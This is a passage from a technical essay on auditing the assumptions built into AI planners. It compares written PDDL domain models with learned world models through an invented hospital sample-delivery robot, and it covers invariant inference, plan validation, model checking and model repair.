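# Auditing what planners assume: written domain models and learned world models

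## Planners and the models they plan with

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can work out a course of action before anyone carries it out. Such a program, called a planner, takes a description of the current situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. Engineers have used planning models for managing road accidents, calibrating machine tools and controlling urban traffic, all of which appear in Chrpa and Vallati's conference tutorial *Knowledge Engineering in Planning*.

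A planner compares actions that nobody has taken yet, so it needs a model to predict what each would lead to. A machine could instead try things out and learn from the results, but *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) points out that real-world trials can be costly, slow or unsafe. The model's predictions rest on assumptions about what each action requires and what it changes. If one of those assumptions is false, a planner can search without error and still return a plan that fails or does harm. Anyone who has to vouch for a planner therefore has to find out what assumptions its model contains. How hard that is depends largely on whether the assumptions are in a file that people can read, a network trained to predict, or the weights of a language model.

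### A blood sample and three actions

In an invented example, a hospital robot has to carry a blood sample from a ward to the laboratory on another floor. It can pick up a sample, take a lift and deliver a sample. A state is the model's description of the situation at one moment, which here covers where the robot is, where the sample is and whether the robot's tray is free. An action changes the state. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and its effects are the facts that it makes true or false. A goal is a condition that the final state has to meet.

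In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for models of this kind, an engineer could describe the robot's abilities like this:

```
(define (domain sample-delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types sample place)
  (:predicates (robot-at ?p - place)
               (sample-at ?s - sample ?p - place)
               (carrying ?s - sample)
               (tray-empty)
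               (lift-links ?from ?to - place))

  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?s - sample ?p - place)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (sample-at ?s ?p) (tray-empty))
    :effect (and (carrying ?s)
                 (not (sample-at ?s ?p))
                 (not (tray-empty))))

  (:action take-lift
    :parameters (?from ?to - place)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (lift-links ?from ?to))
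    :effect (and (robot-at ?to)
                 (not (robot-at ?from))))

  (:action deliver
    :parameters (?s - sample ?p - place)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?p) (carrying ?s))
    :effect (and (sample-at ?s ?p)
                 (tray-empty)
                 (not (carrying ?s)))))
```

The first line names the domain. The `:requirements` line lists the PDDL features the file uses, here the basic subset and types, so that a planner can check whether it supports them. The `:types` line defines two kinds of object, samples and places, and `:predicates` lists the kinds of fact that can be true or false. A word that starts with a question mark is a variable, which the planner replaces with a particular sample or place.

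Each action then has a line of parameters, a precondition and an effect. To pick up sample `?s` at place `?p`, the robot and the sample must both be at that place, and the tray must be empty. Afterwards the robot is carrying the sample, the sample is no longer at the place, and the tray is no longer empty. To take the lift, the robot must be at the starting place, and a lift must link it to the destination. Afterwards the robot is at the destination and no longer at the starting place. To deliver a sample to a place, the robot must be there and carrying the sample. Afterwards the sample is at that place, the tray is empty, and the robot is no longer carrying the sample.

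A second file describes one particular job:

```
(define (problem morning-round)
  (:domain sample-delivery)
  (:objects s1 - sample  ward lab - place)
  (:init (robot-at ward) (sample-at s1 ward) (tray-empty)
         (lift-links ward lab) (lift-links lab ward))
  (:goal (sample-at s1 lab)))
```

It refers to the domain, lists the objects, gives the facts that hold at the start and states the goal. A planner can find a solution by working backwards. Only `deliver` can make `(sample-at s1 lab)` true, and it requires the robot to be at the laboratory with the sample on board. `take-lift` can bring the robot there, and `pick-up` can put the sample on the tray. The plan has three steps, and the model predicts a state after each of them:

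| Step | Facts that hold afterwards, apart from the lift links |
|---|---|
| (start) | robot at ward, sample at ward, tray empty |
| `(pick-up s1 ward)` | robot at ward, robot carrying sample |
| `(take-lift ward lab)` | robot at lab, robot carrying sample |
| `(deliver s1 lab)` | robot at lab, sample at lab, tray empty |

Together the three actions define a transition function, the rule that gives the next state for each state and action. If *s* is the set of facts that hold now, and action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), facts to add add(*a*) and facts to remove del(*a*), then whenever every member of pre(*a*) is in *s*, the next state is

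*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

Nobody has to write out the transition function case by case. With one sample and two places, the robot's world has six states (two positions for the robot times three for the sample). With five samples and ten places, all linked by lifts, it has about 1.6 million, and the same three action definitions cover them all. When outcomes are uncertain, the transition function gives probabilities, written *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). For example, the lift might bring the robot to the laboratory with probability 0.98 and leave it on the ward with probability 0.02.

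An omission from such a file is also an assumption, with the same force as a written one. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the language's first manual, specifies that a fact stays as it was if an action's effects do not mention it, and that a fact missing from the initial list is false unless the file declares otherwise. If the engineer had forgotten `(lift-links lab ward)`, the planner would treat the robot's return to the ward as impossible. If an action has no precondition, the planner assumes that the robot can always take it.

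The names in the file, however, mean less than they seem to. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains that predicates have "no intrinsic meaning" apart from equality. A predicate's meaning depends on which actions change it and where it is true at the start. An engineer could replace `carrying` with `p17` throughout and the planner would return the same plan. A human reader who sees "carrying" will tend to picture an upright tube on a steady tray, but the model doesn't specify any of those details.

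The file also leaves out temperature. Suppose this sample is useless unless it stays cold. The file contains no fact about cold, no action that warms or chills anything, and no measure of time, so a sample that reaches the laboratory after two hours in a stalled lift has the same description as one that arrives in two minutes. The three-step plan is correct by the file in both cases. Adding "the sample is not warm" to the goal would not help by itself, because `warm` would be false at the start and no action would make it true, so every plan would meet the condition. Ghallab and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a shipment of beans must reach New York unspoiled. That condition, too, rules out plans only if something in the domain can spoil beans.

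The terms "plan" and "policy" apply to planners of every kind. A plan is a fixed list of steps, which suits a world where actions do what the model predicts. A policy is a rule that picks an action in any situation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from what the agent has seen and done so far to a probability for each action. A rollout is a sequence of predicted steps that a model produces when a program repeatedly applies it to its own output. The table above shows a short rollout. Oh reserves "trajectory" for steps that happened in the real environment. This distinction is useful because an audit often consists mainly of comparing rollouts with trajectories.

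### From STRIPS to PDDL

Written models of this form go back to a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver whose operators each had a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. Pushing an object from *m* to *n* required the robot and the object to be at *m*; it deleted both of those facts and added that both were at *n*. The lists addressed a difficulty that Nilsson and Fikes (1970) had described in *STRIPS*, a technical note. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed special axioms for everything an action left unchanged, such as a statement that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Researchers call this the frame problem. STRIPS listed only what changes and assumed that the rest persists. This convention greatly reduces search, but whoever writes the lists must make them complete.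 In the 1971 paper, for example, the operator for moving the robot must also delete the record of which way the robot was facing, even though the direction is not one of the operator's parameters. If an engineer forgets that line, the model keeps a heading that may no longer be true.

A committee led by Drew McDermott created PDDL in 1998 as a common notation for a planning competition, so that different planners could attempt the same problems. The committee meant the language to express the "physics" of a domain and leave out "advice" about which actions to prefer. This reflects a separation between the planning engine and the domain model, which Chrpa and Vallati describe as the field's main assumption. The separation lets people develop and test each independently.

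In practice, physics and advice are hard to tell apart. Chrpa and Vallati report on a 2016 modelling contest in which teams had to describe a hero who moves through a dungeon and dies on entering a monster's room without a sword. The competitors wrote preconditions that forbid the hero to enter unarmed. Planners handle such a file more easily, but it treats a fatal move as impossible, and a reader cannot tell from the precondition alone whether it records a fact about the dungeon or a modeller's preference.

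### Three places for the same knowledge

Suppose the hospital's engineers had recorded thousands of deliveries and trained a neural network on them instead of writing the file. In Oh's general design, one part of the network turns camera images and other readings into a compact list of numbers, which serves as the state. Another part, called a learned dynamics model, predicts the next list from the current list and an action. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays board games and Atari games by searching through such predictions, is the best-known planner that uses a learned dynamics model.

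An engineer can query this network as often as needed, for example to predict what follows from a given state if the robot takes the lift. The network outputs another list of numbers, none of which is labelled with a name such as `carrying`. Some designs add a decoder that turns the predicted state back into an image, which lets the engineer see a single prediction but not the general rule behind it. Whether the network's state represents temperature would depend on what the recordings contained and what the training rewarded, and nobody could tell by reading the weights the way they would read a precondition.

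A long rollout from the PDDL file follows exactly from the file, whether or not the file is accurate. In a learned model, as Oh notes, errors can build up because each prediction starts from the last. If each step independently had a 99 per cent chance of being right, a fifty-step rollout would have only about a 60 per cent chance of being right throughout.

A language model holds knowledge of deliveries in a third form. It is trained largely to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in vast amounts of text, including many accounts of what people did and what happened next. Zhu shows how this one task can cover the jobs of both a policy and a dynamics model. If a record alternates between observations and actions, the policy's job is to predict the next action from what came before, and the dynamics model's job is to predict the observation after an action. The same weights do both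 jobs, and no separate part of the model holds the rules of the world.

A language model asked to plan the blood delivery might well propose a cooled container, since writing about blood transport often mentions one, but it might omit the container if the request were worded differently. Zhu cautions that a model that produces plausible sequences may not accurately represent what actions cause, and that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

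### Conflicting senses of "explicit"

Researchers often sort these cases into explicit and implicit world models, but they define the terms differently. Oh calls a world model explicit if an agent can query it directly to simulate future states, rewards or observations. By this definition, MuZero's network is explicit, although no one can read it, and language models are implicit because they have no standalone dynamics function. In *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use "explicit" for dynamics that people have implemented by hand in an executable simulator and "implicit" for dynamics that a model has learned, which makes MuZero's network implicit.

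Zhu uses "explicit" in a third sense, to describe the training rather than the trained model. World modelling becomes explicit in this sense when developers train a language model specifically on records of actions and their consequences. The meaning of "world model" has also changed. Fikes and Nilsson used the term for a description of a single state, while Zhu defines it as a learned representation, which excludes PDDL files.

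These differences matter for an audit because a report that a planner "uses an explicit world model" may mean that auditors can read its rules or only that they can query a network. Three plainer terms avoid this ambiguity.

| Where the knowledge sits | Oh | Chen and colleagues | Plainer term |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL file or simulator code | outside the scheme, which covers learned models | explicit | written domain model |
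| Network that predicts the next state | explicit | implicit | learned dynamics model |
| Weights of a language model | implicit | implicit | implicit world knowledge |

A written domain model describes the available actions, what each requires and what each changes, in a formal language or in code that people can read. It need not have a human author. Chen and colleagues have language models write simulators from plain-language descriptions, and they claim that these simulators have the advantages of explicit models because anyone can inspect and rerun the code. A learned dynamics model is a trained network that takes a state and an action and predicts what follows. An auditor can query it but cannot read it. Implicit world knowledge consists of regularities about the world that shape a system's output without any separate component that states or predicts them.

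A single language model can be a learned dynamics model or a source of implicit world knowledge, depending on how an agent uses it. Zhu describes web-browsing agents that use a language model as a separate simulator, which predicts what a page will show after a click so that the agent can compare options. Used this way, the model is a learned dynamics model, and an auditor can compare its predictions with the real pages. When the same model picks the next click directly, its knowledge of web pages is implicit, and the auditor has no intermediate prediction to check.

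## What an audit of a planner's assumptions has to answer

An audit of a planner's assumptions has to answer four questions: what the model assumes (content), whether those assumptions hold where the planner will operate (truth), whether the planner acts on them (use), and what the model does not represent at all (omission).

For the sample-delivery robot, content is the easiest of these, because anyone who knows PDDL can read the file. The definition of `take-lift`, for example, assumes that the ride succeeds whenever its two preconditions hold. Someone has to go to the lift to check whether this is true. If they find that after eight in the evening it runs only for people with a staff card, the file would state the assumption clearly, but the assumption would be false every night.

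To test whether the planner uses a line in the file, the auditor can change that line and run the planner again. Without `(lift-links ward lab)`, the robot has no way to reach the laboratory, so the planner should report that no plan exists. If it returns the same three steps, it is using something else, such as an older copy of the file or a route that a programmer built into the control software. The file can also omit something that matters. The sample must stay cold, but the file doesn't mention temperature, so the auditor will have to learn from the laboratory staff that it matters.

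An auditor who can read the model can therefore answer only the content question directly, and in a deployed system may not be able to answer even that. Vallati and McCluskey observe in *A Quality Framework for Automated Planning Knowledge Models* that once experts have tested a model, engineers usually reformulate it to speed up planning, and that automated reformulation tends to make it harder for people to interpret. Software may also assemble the problem file from sensors and databases in a way that is hard to reproduce later. An auditor has to find out which version of the model the planner runs on and keep copies of the problems the planner received.

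### Definitions of a good domain model

*Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2016) gives definitions of quality that make some of these questions more exact. Most of these definitions compare the model with a requirements specification, which describes the problems the planner has to solve and the plans that would be acceptable. The specification may be a formal document or a set of diagrams, or it may exist only in experts' minds.

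| Property | Definition | How the robot's model could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Every assertion in the model is true once its terms stand for the intended things in the requirements | The lift needs a staff card at night |
| Consistency | At least one interpretation, intended or not, makes every assertion true | An action both adds a fact and adds its negation |
| Completeness | Every plan that solves a problem in the model is acceptable, and the model can produce every acceptable plan | Some deliveries need a second lift that the file leaves out |
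| Adequacy | The language can express the requirements in enough detail for a complete model | The requirements set a time limit and the language has no durations |
| Operationality | A particular planner finds an acceptable plan within set limits on time and memory | The planner takes an hour to plan a ten-minute delivery |

A model can be complete without being accurate. Suppose the file also had an action for climbing stairs, which the robot can't do, but none of the required jobs included stairs. The action would be false but would never appear in a plan, so testers who looked only at plans would not find it until someone added a staircase to a problem file.

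McCluskey and colleagues also describe how to check accuracy. The auditor lists every instance of each action for the objects in a problem file, translates its preconditions and effects into statements about the application, and checks that whenever the preconditions hold, the action is possible and has those effects. With five samples and ten places, the robot's file yields 200 instances. That is manageable compared with the 1.6 million states they cover, but each instance has to be right in every state where its preconditions hold. The check is also informal if the requirements are. In practice, the paper reports, people often validate a model only by seeing whether a planner can produce an acceptable plan from it, although one acceptable plan doesn't show that the next will be acceptable.

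### An argument that covers every plan

A written model allows an auditor to do better than sample plans, by way of a short argument:

1. Every plan that the model allows meets the requirements.
2. The planner returns only plans that the model allows.
3. Therefore every plan that the planner returns meets the requirements.

The auditor can check a requirement without following the planner's search, which may run to millions of steps. Suppose the hospital requires that the robot never carry two samples at once. This requirement is met if either the tray is empty and the robot carries nothing, or the tray is not empty and the robot carries exactly one sample. That condition holds at the start of the morning round. `pick-up` requires an empty tray, so the robot goes from carrying nothing to carrying one sample. `deliver` removes the only sample and leaves the tray empty. `take-lift` changes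 neither fact. No action can break the condition, so it holds after a plan of any length, with any number of samples. The proof works because the file lists every way the relevant facts can change.

The first premise needs a requirement that someone can state in the model's vocabulary, such as "the robot carries at most one sample" but not "the sample is still usable". It also needs a proof like the one above or an exhaustive check. Model checking explores every reachable state, but McCluskey and colleagues point out that larger models have too many states for this. Engineers then fall back on test cases, as NASA's did with the Remote Agent, a planner that flew on the Deep Space 1 probe. A proof also covers only the states that the model predicts. If a porter puts a second tube on the tray, the robot carries two samples despite the proof, so the premise holds for the real hospital only if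 the model is accurate.

The second premise requires that the planner have no relevant bugs or that a separate program check its output. VAL, a plan validator for PDDL, executes a plan according to the rules of the language, independently of the planner that produced it. Checking a plan this way is much easier than proving the planner correct. The validator must use the same file that the auditor examined, and the robot must carry out the plan as written.

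The requirements also have to be right. If the hospital's specification requires only that every sample reach the laboratory, a plan that delivers warm blood meets it, and no step of the argument will reveal the mistake. People may notice it when they see the plans. Vallati and McCluskey include this in their framework as "activation", in which using a model leads to changes in the specification, for instance when an unexpected result exposes a missing requirement.

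### Assumptions that nobody writes down

A sceptic can object that written models also depend on unwritten assumptions, so they differ less from trained networks than they seem to. This objection has a long history in AI, and much of it is correct.

An audit begins with preconditions. McCarthy's *Circumscription* considers what a traveller needs in order to cross a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible with each other. We can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem. The `take-lift` action has two preconditions, but the ride also depends on electric power, a working door, a floor that can bear the robot's weight and the absence of a fire alarm, and no finite list of such conditions would be complete.

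McCarthy's remedy was to write that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and then to conjecture that the only things preventing it are those that follow from the known facts. He called this form of reasoning circumscription. Its conclusions are correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account, and new facts can overturn them. In *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles* (McCarthy 2001), a plan to fly from Glasgow to Moscow can be shown to work until McCarthy adds, without changing any earlier facts, that the traveller has lost the ticket. The robot's file, by contrast, has no general clause about things that prevent a ride, so an engineer who adds "the lift is out of order" to the initial facts will get the same plan as before unless they also edit the preconditions of `take-lift`.

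The frame problem concerns the effects of actions, and McCarthy and Hayes first posed it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that a domain with *M* actions and *N* properties would need almost *M* × *N* extra axioms to state what each action leaves unchanged. STRIPS avoids these axioms by assuming that any fact not listed in an action's effects persists. The encyclopedia describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

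The default that facts stay the same can still be wrong. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that whether most things stay the same depends on which predicates one chooses. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching the fridge on or off changes a fact about every particle. A hospital engineer can face the same problem with ordinary predicates, since it is sensible to carry `sample-at` forward through a lift ride but not `fresh`.

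PDDL's rule that facts missing from the initial list are false is a case of the closed-world assumption. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defines this as assuming that a positive fact is false if no proof of it exists. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight does not make that trip. The rule saves a great deal of writing, since false facts usually far outnumber true ones, but it presumes total knowledge of the domain. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown.

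Reiter also showed that the closed-world rule can produce contradictions. Suppose a database records only that a sample is on the ward or in the laboratory. The record proves neither location, so the rule makes both false, which contradicts the record. A plain list of facts like the robot's initial state avoids the contradiction only because the engineer cannot record such uncertainty in it. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) contains two related assumptions, that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist and that different names refer to different individuals. Under the first assumption, the robot's planner treats the corridor as having no people or machines other than those listed.

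The objection is right that no written model is complete. Written models still differ from learned ones, though, because the unwritten assumptions of a PDDL file follow from a few published rules. An auditor can therefore generate many of them. The robot's file has three actions and five predicates, which makes fifteen combinations. The effects mention seven, and in the other eight the action leaves the predicate unchanged by default. One of these defaults is that a lift ride does not change what the robot is carrying, so the auditor can ask whether tubes ever fall off the tray. The auditor can list every missing lift link in the same way.

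This procedure can't produce anything outside the file's vocabulary, such as temperature or fire alarms. But the auditor can search the file and be certain that temperature is absent, though deciding that it matters takes knowledge from elsewhere. Repairs are also made in one place, so a new precondition on `take-lift` applies to every ride in every future plan. The list of possible preconditions never ends, so someone has to decide when to stop. Vallati and McCluskey adopt a practical rule from earlier work on conceptual models, which is to stop when further modelling would bring less benefit than using the model.

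### Auditing without a document

If the planner relies on a network, an auditor has no vocabulary to search. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) write that whatever a language-model agent has in place of a world model is usually spread across prompts, weights, stored documents, tools and controller code, which makes it hard to inspect or update. They propose putting the agent's knowledge of actions in a PDDL specification instead of the ordinary-language descriptions that today's agents typically rely on.

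Until someone does that, the auditor has to supply both the terms and the questions. McCarthy allowed for this in 1980, when he wrote that people can often usefully analyse a program's behaviour by treating it as if it believed certain sentences, even when it does not work by manipulating sentences. The analyst supplies those sentences, so an auditor who doesn't know that blood can spoil will not vary the temperature in a test or mention spoilage in the report.

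A common method is to hold a task fixed, change one thing and compare what the planner does. Upreti and colleagues recommend such perturbations because they let an evaluator attribute a difference in behaviour to the change. They also note that artificial changes may not resemble real work, that designing them for each task takes a lot of work, and that they miss slow drift and internal states. The results can also be hard to relate to the four questions. If the auditor tells the planner that a sample must stay cold and the plan does not change, the planner may not represent temperature, or it may represent temperature without using it. With a written domain model, the auditor can read the file to see which is the case.

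Such an audit gives evidence about behaviour in the tested cases. If 300 deliveries, drawn at random from those the robot will face, all go well, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one per cent. That bound holds only while the robot's work resembles the sample. The proof about the tray holds whichever deliveries come up, provided the model is accurate.

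### Whether good predictions are enough

Many engineers would answer that a system that predicts well does not need a readable model. People care whether the blood arrives usable, and a network trained on thousands of real deliveries might have learned the effect of a stalled lift on a warm day, which the PDDL file omits. Written models also have to pass real-world tests before anyone should trust them. If testing establishes trust in both cases, readability seems to be just a convenience for the auditor.

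This argument is strong when the tests are plentiful, resemble the planner's future work and include the outcomes that matter. Planning itself makes that resemblance harder to achieve. A planner compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick actions whose results the model overestimates. A model that is accurate on the deliveries people used to make may be much less accurate on those the planner chooses.

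A system can also pass a benchmark but fall short on a more specific measure of the ability that the benchmark seems to show, which Upreti and colleagues call "capability overstatement." They predict that agents with explicit, maintainable models will do better on their specific measures than agents without such models, even when overall scores are equal. They have not yet tested this, and they accept that a purely neural agent could in principle meet the same criteria.

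The better reason for wanting a readable model is that an auditor can work out the effects of a change before it happens. If the hospital closes the lift for a month, an engineer can delete two facts from the problem file and know how the deletion will affect every plan. To learn how a network will respond to the closure, someone has to test it again, unless its rules can be recovered from its choices. Some theorems show that this is possible under strict conditions.

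## Checking a written domain model

Engineers can find many mistakes in a planning file before a robot moves, and it saves work to run the cheap checks first. Suppose that whoever wrote the sample-delivery file forgot the line in `take-lift` that removes the robot from its starting place:

```
(:action take-lift
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (lift-links ?from ?to))
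  :effect (robot-at ?to))
```

In the file, the robot is both on the ward and in the laboratory after one ride. The file still has no rule about keeping samples cold.

### Reviewing the requirements with experts

The engineer first restates the file in ordinary sentences and reviews them with people who know the work. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) call this kind of check validation in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*. Validation establishes whether a model represents the experts' knowledge and aims, while verification establishes whether a system meets its specified requirements.

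A porter who hears that the robot can always take the lift will mention the staff card. The missing line, which should remove the robot's old location, is harder to catch this way. "After the ride, the robot is at the destination" is true, and everyone in the room will assume that the robot has left the ward. The engineer would have to spell out that, according to the file, the robot is at the destination and also still where it was. A list of the predicates that each action leaves unchanged would not help, because `take-lift` still changes `robot-at` by adding the destination.

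### Syntax and type checks

A parser finds unbalanced brackets and misspelt keywords, and a type checker finds arguments of the wrong kind. *VAL*, the plan validator from King's College London, runs both checks before it validates a plan. The type check would fail if the engineer had written `(sample-at ?p ?s)`, with the place first, but it would pass if they had swapped `?from` and `?to`, since both are places. The faulty `take-lift` also passes, because everything left in it is legal PDDL.

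*A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, by Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, uses a scale from earlier work. A file that gets this far is "compilable" on that scale. The next levels are "runnable", when a planner can solve at least some of the intended problems with the file, and "proven", when the file meets the application's requirements.

People are not very good at finding even these errors by eye. In *MyPDDL*, Strobel and Kirsch (2020) tested an editor that colours valid PDDL according to its context and leaves mistakes white. The eight participants knew a programming language with similar brackets but had never used PDDL, which they learned from a 30-minute video. They searched two 54-line files, one with the colouring and one without, and had six minutes to find the 17 errors in each. On average they found 10.3 errors with the colouring and 7.6 without it (*p* = 0.03). Two people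 found every error with the colouring, and nobody did without it, but one participant did worse with it.

With only eight novices, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and even with help they missed about four errors in ten. Most of the planted errors were misspellings, stray characters and undeclared names, many of which a parser would report at once. One file contains an error similar to the lift error. Its action for loading a package has `ay` instead of `at`, and correcting only the spelling leaves the package both in the vehicle and at its old location, which no colouring scheme would show.

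### Invariants and other static analysis

An invariant is a statement that holds in the initial state and in every state that actions can reach from it, such as "the robot never carries two samples". A program can derive some invariants from the file without running a planner. TIM, a tool from the late 1990s, does this for STRIPS-style models. For each parameter of each action, it records which facts about that object the action requires, removes and adds (Fox and Long, 2011, *The Automatic Inference of State Invariants in TIM*).

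For a sample, `pick-up` replaces `sample-at` with `carrying`, `deliver` does the reverse, and `take-lift` changes neither. So every sample is always either at exactly one place or on the robot, never both, although nobody wrote this rule in the file.

The robot needs a different method, because the file has no object that stands for it, only the predicate `robot-at`. For such cases TIM counts. If every action that adds a fact of some kind also removes one of the same kind, the number of those facts never changes. The correct `take-lift` removes one `robot-at` and adds one, and the robot starts in one place, so

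|{*p* : robot-at(*p*)}| = 1

in every reachable state. The faulty action adds a location without removing one, so TIM can no longer derive this equation, and it drops out of the results. This is the first check that exposes the planted error, provided that someone notices the gap. An auditor will notice it more reliably by listing the expected invariants before running the tool.

An invariant can be missing from TIM's output even when the file is correct. Fox and Long argue that everything TIM derives is true of the model, but they do not claim that it derives everything that is true. For example, in a standard puzzle about stacking blocks on a table that always has room, TIM could not infer that the table is always clear. The auditor has to work out whether each gap comes from the file or from the tool.

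The method has found real mistakes, including flaws in published benchmark domains, but it cannot supply a distinction that the domain's author never stated. Fox and Long give the example of an action for flying. If its author forgets to restrict it to aircraft, packages can fly too, and TIM will show them among the things that can fly.

Richer versions of PDDL make the analysis harder. In *Extending TIM domain analysis to handle ADL constructs*, Cresswell, Fox and Long (2002) give the example of moving a briefcase, which also moves whatever is inside it, so the effect depends on the state. They considered a shortcut that assumes at most one such conditional effect applies at a time. When two apply together, the shortcut misses states that the actions can reach, so some of the invariants it produces are false. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the tool properly supports every feature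 the file uses.

### Validating sample plans

The next step is to generate plans and check them with VAL. VAL accepts the usual three-step delivery under the faulty file because, with only one sample to deliver, the robot never needs to be back on the ward.

A second sample, `s2`, makes the difference. The robot should deliver the first, ride back, collect the second and ride down again, which takes seven steps. The faulty file allows a plan of five:

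| Step | Robot's location in the faulty file | Robot's location in the correct file |
|---|---|---|
| `(pick-up s1 ward)` | ward | ward |
| `(take-lift ward lab)` | ward and lab | lab |
| `(deliver s1 lab)` | ward and lab | lab |
| `(pick-up s2 ward)` | ward and lab | action not possible |
| `(deliver s2 lab)` | ward and lab | not reached |

A planner that looks for the shortest plan will find this shortcut. VAL will accept the resulting plan because it follows from the faulty file. An audit will reveal the error only if someone reads the plan and asks how the robot got back upstairs, or if the auditor has already listed this plan as one that must fail.

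VAL helps more with the opposite mistake, where a good plan fails. It reports which precondition did not hold and how the state would have to change to satisfy it. Given the five-step plan and the correct file, it would report that `(robot-at ward)` must be made true, which points to the missing ride back. Because VAL describes only the needed change in state, the engineer still has to decide whether to correct the plan or the file.

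Cesta and colleagues describe manual inspection of plans as slow, expensive and error-prone, and they add the familiar warning that testing can reveal errors but cannot prove there are none. The faulty file would pass a test suite of one-sample jobs, however many jobs the suite contained.

### Searching for forbidden states

Model checking does not depend on well-chosen examples. The auditor states a property that must always hold, and a model checker searches the reachable states for a sequence of actions that breaks it, called a counterexample. If the search finishes without finding one, none exists for that problem file. For example, if the property is that the robot is never in two places, a checker run on the ordinary one-sample job would return a counterexample with a single action, `(take-lift ward lab)`.

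Cesta and colleagues applied the technique to MrSPOCK, a planner for the European Space Agency's Mars Express probe. They translated its model into the input languages of two model checkers, NuSMV and UPPAAL, so they could check requirements such as "whenever the spacecraft makes observations, it later communicates with Earth". Part of MrSPOCK's knowledge was in the solving program rather than in the model, including the rule that maintenance windows must be two to five orbits apart. Checking only the model would not have revealed that rule. The team also verified finished plans.

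A counterexample can also mislead. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) points out that a model checker normally ignores the planner's goal, so it can report action sequences that no sound planner would return. In one example, a microwave oven goes into an error state if someone starts it with the door open. A checker reports "start oven" as a counterexample, but a planner given the goal of heating food would not return that sequence, because it heats nothing. The plan that works closes the door first.

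The hospital could run into the same problem. Suppose it wants to avoid wasted trips, so the robot must never be in the laboratory with an empty tray while the only sample is still on the ward. Even with the correct file, a checker will report that the robot can ride down without the sample. An engineer might then add a precondition that the robot must be carrying something to use the lift, but this would leave the robot stuck in the laboratory after its first delivery. Shrinah and Eder warn that designers can restrict a model in this way to remove a fault that would never have appeared in a plan.

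Their remedy is to include the goal in the search. If *p* is the safety property, *g* the goal and F means "at some point", the checker tests

*p′* = ¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*).

A counterexample to *p′* must break the safety property and reach the goal. Each action also gets a condition that blocks it once the goal holds, because a planner stops there. This stricter test still detects the planted lift error, since the three-step delivery reaches the goal and passes through a state with the robot in two places.

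Shrinah and Eder tried the method on a planning benchmark about cave divers, who use up one oxygen tank for each swim or photograph. The safety property was that a diver must never be underwater, away from the entrance, with no full tank within reach.

| What the checker had to satisfy | Counterexample it found |
|---|---|
| Break the safety property | The diver swims in with one tank and runs out of air |
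| Also take the photograph | The diver takes the photograph and runs out of air |
| Also return to the surface | The diver completes the job, then dives again and runs out of air |
| The same, with all actions blocked once the goal holds | None |

They conclude that the model is safe for this goal, but the second row shows that the domain file itself allows fatal plans. Only the instruction to return to the surface, which is in the problem file, excludes them. If someone leaves that instruction out of a later problem file, the planner can return a plan that drowns the diver. The remedy also covers only one goal at a time, so an auditor has to repeat it for every goal the planner may receive.

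Their formula also accepts sequences that their definition excludes. They define a valid counterexample as one with no unnecessary steps, and limit the method to planners that never produce such steps. In the hospital, though, the robot could ride down empty, ride back and then make the normal delivery. The formula would accept this sequence because it breaks the rule about wasted trips and reaches the goal, even though the first two rides are unnecessary. An auditor would have to discard such cases separately. The diving example doesn't show this problem, because a diver without air cannot go on to finish the job.

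Finding no counterexample in an unconstrained search is still the stronger result, because it covers every goal from that starting state. So it makes sense to run the unconstrained search first and add the goal only if that search finds a counterexample.

### Repairing the file from good and bad plans

The repair for the lift error is obvious once someone has found the cause. In a larger file, an engineer may know only which plans behave wrongly. Repair programs take a list of plans that should work and a list that should fail, and look for changes to preconditions and effects that produce those results. The engineer might instead want to state a rule, such as that the robot is never in two places. Bercher and colleagues discuss almost the same rule for a truck. They report that programs can infer it from a model, but they know of no repair method that can yet enforce it.

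So the engineer has to supply plans. If the three-step delivery must work and the five-step plan must fail at its fourth step, either of two single edits meets both requirements. One restores the missing deletion in `take-lift`, which is the right repair. The other removes `(tray-empty)` from the effects of `deliver`, but then the tray would stay full and the robot could never pick up a second sample. Searching for the smallest change therefore cannot identify the right repair. Adding the seven-step plan, which includes a second pick-up, to the list of plans that should work rules out the wrong one.

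A person would immediately choose correctly because the names `take-lift` and `robot-at` make the intention clear. Language models can use the same clues. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) compared 15 language models with a symbolic program that searches for the smallest repair passing every test. They used 12 competition domains that earlier researchers had damaged by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. Some prompts contained only the damaged file, and others also included the test plans.

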